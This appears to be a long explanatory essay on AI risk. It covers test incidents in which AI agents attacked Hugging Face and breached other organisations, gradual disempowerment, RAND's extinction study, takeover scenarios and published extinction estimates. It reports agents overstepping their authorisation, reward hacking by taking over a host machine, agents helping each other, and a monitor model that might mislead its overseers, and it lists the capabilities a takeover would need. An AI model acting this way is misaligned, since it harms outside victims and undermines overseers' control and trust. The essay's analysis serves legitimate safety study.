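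AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. Out-Law adds that AISI hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI's tests are therefore weaker evidence of knowing disobedience than the attack on Hugging Face, where the instructions were explicit. They are also a better example of supervision, because AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, began investigating within an hour and stopped the tests.

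Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos published ran on 15 systems. Within two weeks, two leading developers and a government tester had each admitted that AI agents had acted against outsiders during tests, so it is hard to blame the incidents on one company's carelessness.

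### Early warning or badly run tests

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It adds that its products have protections that the test lacked. In a later experiment, adding the standard instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the models' tendency to break into other systems by more than a factor of 100. On this reading, the models were gaming a score, as AI systems have done for years, and the lesson is to build better tests. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, but that is hard to believe because the victim had already reported the attack to the police.

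One of the investigators is more pessimistic and, in the subtitle of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's review of how it trained the research model. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools didn't allow. It took over the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one training run. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage, the company concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

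The two readings are partly compatible. Bad test design gave the agents an opportunity, and they had learned in training to take such opportunities. The takeover argument also implies that training will produce a score-seeking AI when it rewards results without determining what the AI aims for. So it is fair to say that the agents in the attack were only gaming their score, but that offers little reassurance about systems that can do more damage in pursuit of a score.

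The evidence that the agents had any aim beyond their scores is much weaker. Many of them risked or gave up their own runs to gather information for the others, which would be odd if they aimed to survive. An AI might still accept its own shutdown to further an aim its copies share, but the records contain no evidence that these agents had an aim that would outlast the test. The attack was a very large unauthorised action, and OpenAI's training records suggest a lasting tendency behind it. None of the incidents came close to an irreversible loss of control.

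AI agents' willingness to help each other may matter more than self-preservation, because developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI. METR faced this problem when the records were so long that it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies, but couldn't rule out that the model had misled it.

The investigation's agreed scope also excluded the questions that would best separate the two readings: how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI answered part of the first question in its own report, and nobody has publicly answered the second. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report, though METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted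 otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report objected to these "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

The incidents have some of the realism that the 19 studies lacked. They also cast doubt on the review's most reassuring result, that AI systems probably don't understand their own situation. The agents in July had read about the test they were taking, worked out that other agents were taking it too, and reasoned about how their scorer would judge them, even if they got part of it wrong. But the incidents have no comparison group, so nobody knows how often the same models would have attacked outsiders if every task had been solvable. Measuring that rate would do more to settle the argument than reporting another incident.

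### Developers' judgments of their own models

In late September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a Reuters report based on The Wall Street Journal. The July agents had the same fault, and OpenAI had stopped training the research model behind them two months earlier. The new result suggests the tendency isn't confined to one unusual model. It is also a success for testing, since OpenAI found the problem before release.

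Anthropic rates the misalignment risk of its own model, Claude Opus 5.5, as "low". METR had earlier agreed that the risk was low, but only for the mid-July models.

A low rating may be consistent with the breaches. A model could overstep its instructions fairly often and still be unable to cause a catastrophe, either because it isn't skilled enough or because people would catch it in time. There is less reason to be confident that people would catch it than there was before July, because OpenAI's staff had looked into an alarm about their agents two weeks before the attack and let the test continue.

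## How people could lose influence without any takeover

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke explicit instructions. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. If machines did nearly all the work, companies and governments would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the argument in six claims:

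1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems useful partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
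5. A loss of influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The paper came out in January 2025. A later version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Position papers argue for a view, so the conference's acceptance doesn't confirm any of the six claims.

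### Why institutions serve people at all

Most of the argument depends on the second claim. A government funded by taxes has a reason to build schools and roads, because they help people earn more. A company that needs engineers has to pay them well, and a general who needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly. None of this requires kindness, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than elections do. They also suspect that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

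A society's reliance on its people gives them only modest protection, as the famines under Stalin and Mao show. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things while relying on people, but they think such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A system that ran on machines might survive without meeting those needs.

People earn wages by making things and spend them on things other people make. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and labour's share at about 60%. Both figures use data available in 2024, so they miss any effect AI has had in the past two years. The paper describes the labour share as stable for over a century, but this depends on the measure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for non-farm businesses has fallen by several percentage points since 2000. That fall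 began long before AI could do office work, so a falling labour share isn't enough to show that AI is responsible.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. AI might do both, and companies would have strong reasons to let it. They can copy software cheaply, whereas a doctor takes years to train, and they don't have to pay software a minimum wage. The change could also reinforce itself. A student who expects AI to read X-rays may decide not to become a radiologist, and then hospitals have to buy the AI.

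Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI that writes, recommends and reads could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

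In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts this point about culture but expects people to remain the audience. He argues that people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are thriving. That seems too optimistic if the content also shapes what people count as thriving.

### A state that stops needing wages

A country might raise $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike would cost its government $5 billion in wage taxes, plus the taxes it would have collected on the profits of idle companies. A school programme that raised wages by a tenth would bring in $6 billion a year. If it cost $4 billion, even a finance minister who cared only about the budget would support it.

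Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Revenue has doubled to $200 billion, but only $10 billion of it, or 5%, comes from wages. The same strike now costs the government about $0.8 billion, and most companies carry on as usual. The school programme still costs $4 billion but brings in only $1 billion. If one AI company also pays a third of all taxes, ministers will worry much more about that company leaving than about the strike.

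Citizens would still have their votes, courts and property, and there would be more money to share. The right to vote has never depended on paying wage taxes, and pensioners, who pay little of them, often gain from elections. But most workers have a reason to protect pensions because they expect to draw one, and human officials carry out the result of the vote. If machines under the government's command did the work of the police and the civil service, citizens would have much less power to enforce an election result and would have to trust the government to accept a loss.

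The assumption that revenue would double may be too optimistic. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models countries that tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main calibration, automation raises output by 12% but shifts income towards capital. Such countries would probably have to collect a larger share of output in taxes, charge people for public services, or devote a smaller share of spending to those services. If foreigners own the new capital, much of the income escapes tax. The model also assumes that everyone keeps a job, so it probably understates the problem. A government in this position would be short of money and have less reason to spend it on its citizens.

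### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine name this loss of incentive after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty. A government that sells oil needs some people to pump it and others to guard it, but has little financial reason to educate the rest. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

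Political scientists disagree about how general the pattern is. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s and later earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman's ruler expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers put staying in power first, so their spending on the population depends on which threats they see.

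Democracy seems to help if it comes first. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that already had fairly strong democracies avoided the damage. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

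Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. Drago and Laine expect the curse to be taking hold when revenues look more like those of Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% from oil, or Norway, which gets about 30%. But the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil, and the two countries treat their citizens very differently. Revenue shares are therefore a poor warning sign without some measure of how well a country's institutions work.

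This is encouraging for countries that already have good institutions, but AI could be harder on them than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries. Producing it also takes workers, and in Iran in 1978 striking oil workers helped bring down the Shah. AI might replace both the workers and the police, and the history of oil states doesn't show whether a democracy can survive that.

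### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as well as good. People might hope to use one institution to repair another, for example by voting for a government that protects their incomes. But companies that profit from replacing people could use those profits to sway legislators and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

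A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes, instead of on employers. If the state polices AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what people hear. Economies and democracies that work well could still support each other, as they often do now. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this will be enough, because companies, governments and media would all be under pressure to replace people at the same time.

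### From less influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy produces more than ever.

Rising prices could turn a relative loss into an absolute one. Suppose a family earns $100 a day and spends $10 of it on food and energy. Its income doubles to $200, but AI companies want the same land and electricity, and their bids push the family's food and energy bill up to $100. The family now spends half its income on food and energy. If the bill then doubles, the family has nothing left for rent or anything else, even though GDP could have been rising the whole time.

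The paper then argues that the loss of influence could plausibly end in extinction, because it would be worldwide and permanent, and people need substantial resources to survive. This is its weakest step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate decisions may still be able to take them back, and that delegation permanently disempowers them only if they lose every realistic way to do so. The case for extinction also needs an explanation of why people all over the world would fail to adapt.

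High prices alone don't explain how humans would go extinct. Someone owns the land and the AI companies, and if the AI is obedient, the owners are people who need to eat. Like the selfish ruler who keeps 99% of the world's wealth, they could keep everyone else alive at little cost to themselves. Extinction would require something more, such as owners losing control of their AI, or industries that nobody could stop from making the planet uninhabitable.

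If people permanently lost influence but nobody died, whether this was an existential catastrophe would depend on what replaced human control. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* notes that some versions of this loss could look like a utopia in which benevolent AI manages everything and people flourish. The charity worries that people could hand over control without meaning to, in a way few would endorse.

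### Why obedient AI doesn't prevent this

Suppose ten freight companies each have a 5% profit margin and employ people to approve every contract, which adds 8% to their costs. One company lets its AI sign contracts alone and passes the savings on to customers. The others can't match its price without making a loss, so they dismiss their human approvers too. All ten owners might have preferred to keep people in charge, and every AI did what its owner asked.

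A law requiring human managers would solve the problem within one country, unless foreign companies could undercut the domestic ones. Reversing course gets harder with time. 80,000 Hours expects the organisations that adopt AI first to do well, which encourages the rest to follow. Later, a company's share price may collapse if its board overrules its AI, and officials may not understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

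Davidson doubts that this process would take power from the people at the top. By his count, only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI is truthful, it will warn them that they are about to lose power, and a group that small should be able to agree on how to prevent it. He therefore expects power to end up with a few people. He guesses that an outcome in which AI does what its developers intend and everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

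David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered this sort of argument with two historical examples in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, yet they ended up as figureheads. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. The kings are a doubtful example, because Parliament's supporters beheaded one in 1649 and its allies drove out another in 1688. The aristocrats are a better example, because many kept their land and still lost influence to factory owners.

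The outcome also depends on whom an obedient government AI obeys. If it follows the president personally, the result is narrow control. If it serves the ministry as an institution, the minister may sign whatever it produces, as modern monarchs sign laws. Davidson's argument is a strong reason to doubt the second outcome, as long as ministers notice it happening and can still change the AI's instructions. But it gives anyone outside those few dozen people little reason to expect to keep their own influence.

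### Ownership, taxes and human work

The main economic objection is that wages are only one source of income. Davidson argues that if AI earns nothing for itself, all the income from its work goes to the people who own it. If AI did earn money, governments could tax away more than half of it and give the revenue to people. He sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI own property, since an owner can let AI run a business freely and still keep the profits.

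This is a better defence of humanity's share of the economy than of most people's share. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell explains that labour and capital have so far needed each other, because hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. This limited how far the owners of capital could pull ahead. He thinks Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality grows indefinitely without strong redistribution was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future in which capital no longer needs labour.

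Defenders of the disempowerment argument add that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can usually still work, but someone who lives entirely on dividends can't recover that way. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's harsher comparison of a legal claim over superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon. This is a good reply if the AI doesn't respect human law. If it does, the danger comes from governments and richer owners, whom the law can still restrain.

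Voters could demand redistribution, but *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* observes that democracies redistribute partly out of self-interest, because national power depends on a strong economy. That motive weakens if healthy, educated workers no longer strengthen the economy. Public funds or dividends could protect people's incomes, but people would be wise to secure them while they still have bargaining power.

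Another objection is that people will always want human teachers, nurses and musicians. Drago and Laine don't dispute that parents would prefer a human teacher, but they ask who would pay for the school. Their reply is strong if most people own nothing. If people own shares or receive a public income, they can pay one another, and human work might even become a luxury that earns good wages. Demand for human work is therefore a safeguard only if people already have money from ownership or redistribution.

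### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička (2026), drawing mainly on sociology and history, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In the accounts he criticises, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, each change makes the next one worse and meets little resistance. Real societies argue, strike, pass laws and sometimes riot. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to demand rules on AI.

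Jedlička expects more resistance this time, since many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and may find it easier to organise. People who make their living from the AI industry might form a bloc to defend it, and people who lose their jobs or independence might form another to oppose it. Outcomes would also differ between countries. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers might soften the shock, while China's government could control both the technology and what people hear about it. A uniform, worldwide loss of influence therefore seems unlikely to him.

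He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which reactions to AI's expected arrival become strong enough to redirect its development. On this view, predicting disempowerment could help prevent it. The AI Kill Switch bill in Congress is a small example of a response to dangers that mostly have not happened yet.

The criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who propose taxes and limits on AI's autonomy and do discuss protest, though they expect AI-equipped security forces to make it much less effective. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order, and that the gradual scenario might run for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios still needed them to write scripts. Jedlička makes a convincing case against a smooth decline, but he doesn't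 show that people would win a conflict that began after machines had replaced most workers and police.

Davidson also thinks the problem would develop more slowly than a coup, so people could deal with it as it appears, with better AI to help them. They could do so only if they recognised the problem in time.

### What the evidence shows so far

AI had not displaced workers on a large scale by late 2026. This is weak evidence against the argument, partly because steady total employment can hide losses among people looking for their first job. Kulveit and colleagues also include a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If the model is right, good wages now are little evidence that wages will stay good. Job losses would be hard to interpret too, since companies can blame AI for lay-offs they would have made anyway.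 Even large job losses wouldn't show that the unemployed had lost political influence.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about how people hand decisions to AI. It used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users asked Claude to write romantic messages for them and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one wrote that "it wasn't me".

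In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated conversations with such cases more favorably than average. This supports the fourth of the six claims a little, because a company that trains its AI to please users may be rewarding it for taking over their decisions.

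The study can't show much about society as a whole because it looked at individual consumer conversations and measured mostly the potential for harm. People can also rely on AI without losing control, just as most drivers lose nothing important by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Douglas and Duvenaud worked on both this study and the original paper. The study describes a link between personal reliance and society-wide disempowerment as possible, but did not test it. More direct tests would use the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision.

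## How a catastrophe could become extinction, and how likely it is held to be

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines extinction strictly, as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. This excludes a collapse of society that survivors may be able to reverse. It also excludes irreversible collapse, in which some people remain but can never restore a viable civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and rich but have no realistic way to regain influence over their future.

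All three would be existential catastrophes, but a disaster could kill billions of people without being any of them. The review *Extinction of the human species* similarly notes that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction.

### The last survivors

A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave about 830,000 alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

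Killing those last survivors is a different task from killing most people. Most people depend on the same networks of food, power and trade, so a single failure can reach nearly all of them. The rest live on islands or in remote valleys, and many would cut themselves off as soon as they heard what was happening. If 100 isolated communities each had an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be over 99%.

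An enemy that kept searching for survivors would change those odds, because its later attempts could reach communities the first one missed. An argument that a catastrophe would cause extinction therefore usually needs either something that makes the whole planet uninhabitable or an enemy that keeps killing after civilisation has gone. Extinction could also happen more slowly, if a collapse left so few survivors that the next drought or epidemic killed them.

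### What RAND found

Vermeer led RAND's study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, working with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and left aside whether it would try.

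RAND judged nuclear war the least plausible route to extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to hit everyone or irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

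RAND was less sure about engineered disease, which it could neither establish as a likely extinction risk nor rule out. The main obstacle to extinction was again the isolated communities. An AI would have to find and kill them after most of the people who run power stations and data centres had died, and with today's infrastructure the AI would almost certainly have stopped working by then.

Deliberate heating of the climate was the most worrying scenario. Carbon dioxide alone would probably leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and RAND concluded that enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. It called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it was unclear what part AI would play.

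According to RAND, an AI would need all of the following to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

RAND's study didn't clearly support its hypothesis. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about and couldn't happen by accident in any of the three scenarios, but that it is "not absurd" to think AI could cause it. RAND also acknowledges that an enemy might combine the three methods, so that none would have to kill everybody on its own.

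Other experts disagree about how hard the practical work would be. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an attempt to make such a pathogen would probably fail because so many steps have to go right in the right order. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told the same outlet that he could easily imagine a much cleverer AI tricking a person into doing the laboratory work. His scenario doesn't explain how that person would get all the steps right.

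### If people lose control first

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had the order of events wrong, because an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI could likewise take control by frightening, persuading or paying people. It could then cause extinction by any method, without time pressure.

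A commenter fairly objected that this changes the subject, because RAND had deliberately studied only ways of killing everyone. The Dutch example also has limits. The bombers had an invading army behind them, and the Netherlands regained its freedom five years later because other countries were still fighting. The example fits an AI takeover best if no outside power is left to help.

In that situation, RAND's list of requirements would be shorter. An AI that ruled openly would not need to hide and would already control the factories. But it would still need to be able to run without people, and to have some reason to let them die.

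### The failure-mode preprint

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, covers more outcomes than RAND's study but offers much less evidence about any of them. The Sienickis call it a failure-mode analysis, after a procedure in which engineers score how likely each fault is and how easily they would detect it. They don't carry out that procedure, give no data or probabilities, and never mention RAND's study. The paper is an October 2026 preprint that has not had peer review, and they disclose that they used ChatGPT for language editing, formatting and references. It is useful for its definitions and questions, but it isn't evidence that extinction is likely or unlikely.

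RAND found extinction implausible in its three scenarios unless someone was trying to cause it, whereas the Sienickis argue that an existential catastrophe requires no wish to harm anyone. But the Sienickis don't fully describe how everyone could die without anyone intending it, so they don't refute RAND. Their claim is easier to defend for collapse and disempowerment than for extinction.

They do give a useful formula for adding up the risks. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and *E* any of the three permanent outcomes. If *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three after such a catastrophe, then

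P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

The last term includes gradual disempowerment, which an estimate based only on disasters would miss. The formula also shows why the chance of recovery, *Q*, can mislead on its own. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a moderate catastrophe, from which the world recovers 99% of the time, and a 2% chance of a severe one, from which it recovers half the time. If governments prevent all the moderate ones, *Q* falls from 89% to 50%, even though the total risk also falls slightly.

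### Industry that leaves no room for people

RAND didn't examine a route to extinction in which AI systems, pursuing some other aim, expand their industry until the planet can no longer support people. The systems wouldn't need to hunt for survivors or even think about them.

A catastrophe might become extinction through waste heat, for example. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible. After ten doublings of energy use, it would be about 40 watts per square metre, roughly ten times the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Ten doublings would take 350 years at 2% growth a year, but only ten years if robots built more robots and factories so quickly that energy use doubled every year. Solar power on Earth would add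 less heat, but it would compete with farms for land.

The best-known version is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. CNA's commentary *How would AI kill all humans?* ranks this the second least likely of five scenarios, arguing that the scenario confuses intelligence with power. Paperclip factories would need planning permission, interest groups would go to court, and activists would block the bulldozers, just as people are already resisting new data centres.

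Such obstacles work only while courts and police answer to people, so industrial expansion is best understood as something that could follow an AI takeover or gradual disempowerment. This scenario matters because it removes RAND's requirement that an AI must want to cause extinction, but it assumes that the AI would give up nothing to keep people alive.

### Whether AI would spare people

An all-powerful AI might spare people if it cared about them even slightly, perhaps because it had absorbed a preference for human survival from human writing. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that could build throughout the solar system would lose very little by leaving the planet alone.

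Yudkowsky has answered that a billionaire doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is less than a billionth of his fortune. This shows that being able to spare something easily isn't a reason to give it up, but the hopeful argument is about an AI that already cares slightly about people. Timing is a bigger problem for that argument, because before the AI has built much in space, all its factories are on Earth, and protecting the planet would slow it down. The AI could also care about people in a way they wouldn't want. If it liked human minds, for example, it might keep only a few thousand people, or only simulations of them.

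Trade might also protect people. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But the weaker party may not earn enough to live on. Suppose a worker needs 10 units of energy a day to stay alive, and an AI could do the same work with 2. The AI would do better to keep all 10 for itself. The United States had over 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them. Unlike horses, people own land, but this helps only if the AI respects ownership. Trade would protect people best in the early years, while AI still needed them to maintain its power stations and chip factories.

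An AI might also spare people out of caution. It could suspect that its apparent victory was a test, or that some hidden group could still retaliate. If it had little to gain by killing everyone, even a small chance of a severe penalty would be a reason not to. The usual reply is that survivors might build a rival AI. But the AI could deal with that by taking away their chips and laboratories, which would disempower people without killing them all.

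These arguments make it less certain that an AI takeover would kill everybody, but they give no reason to think a takeover is less likely. Someone who gives a takeover a 20% chance, and expects humanity to survive half of such takeovers, should put the chance of extinction from a takeover at 10%.

### What people have estimated

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agreed with his warning. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate is his own, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk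 from current models low.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, the British government's testing body, put the risk at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), but this figure mostly expresses uncertainty. He had previously put the risk somewhere between 10% and 90%, and decided that the honest course was to take the middle, according to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*.

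He thinks an AI would need only four skills: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts and coordinating many agents. This list, reported in *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026), shares persuasion and concealment with RAND's but omits the ability to keep running without people, which RAND considers essential.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given several figures for the risk. MIRI quotes him as putting the "existential threat" above 50% in April 2024. He also gave a figure of 10 to 20%, which took account of less worried colleagues, and repeated that range in December 2024 for extinction within 30 years. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill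 Humans*).

Commentators usually credit MIRI's leaders with extinction estimates above 90%, which apply if somebody builds superintelligence with roughly current methods. Soares, MIRI's president, was answering a different question, whether humans might be gone in ten years, when he said it looked "more than 50%" likely that "we don't have a decade", according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*.

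Surveys give lower numbers. AI Impacts, a research project that polls AI specialists, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a 2022 tournament for AI experts and for superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions. The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

| Who | Date | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
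| MIRI's leaders | 2023–2025 | Everyone dies, if someone builds superintelligence with roughly current methods | None | Above 90% |
| Soares | October 2026 | Humans are gone | 10 years | Above 50% |
| Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | About 50% |
| Hinton | December 2024 | AI causes extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | About 10% |
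| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 10% |
| AI Impacts, median | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| FRI, median AI expert | 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| FRI, median superforecaster | 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |

### Why an average would mean nothing

The estimates in the table measure different things. MIRI's figure of more than 90% is the chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence. A person who puts that chance at 95%, and the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 60%, should put the chance of extinction in that time at 57%. Someone who also accepts the 95% but puts the chance of superintelligence at 10% should say 9.5%. The sixfold difference comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely superintelligence is within ten years.

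Estimates are also hard to convert from one time span to another. A 10% risk in the next decade might come from a one-off hazard, which would leave the risk by 2100 at 10%. If the same risk recurred every decade, it would add up to about 54% by 2100.

AI Impacts' question combined extinction with severe disempowerment, so it also covered a future in which everyone is alive but powerless. Its wording affected the answers. The median was 5%, but a separate group of researchers gave a median of 10% when asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. In spring 2026, FRI asked its panel about a different outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

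Averaging the estimates would also treat them as independent, but these people read one another's work, and Hinton had already taken other people's opinions into account in his lower figures.

### The case against the numbers

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a critic who says that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". Forecasters have no past extinctions by AI to count, and success at predicting next year's elections doesn't show skill at predicting the end of the species. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Hubinger's figure can hardly meet that standard, because he thought survival was the likelier outcome, so everyone being alive in 2036 wouldn't refute it, and extinction would leave nobody to check it.

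But low estimates, including the superforecasters' 0.38%, have the same weakness. Sceptical arguments can also go out of date. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* argued that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023. METR's study of Anthropic has since found progress speeding up.

The people who give these estimates also have their own interests. Talk of an all-powerful product may attract investors to an AI company, and safety charities depend on donors who are worried about AI. Coxon denies that the warnings are a marketing stunt and says executives sound calmer in public than in private. Sounding calm could also be in the executives' interest, since it discourages regulation. Soares hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years, which suggests he is sincere but doesn't show that he is right.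 These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### Deciding without an agreed number

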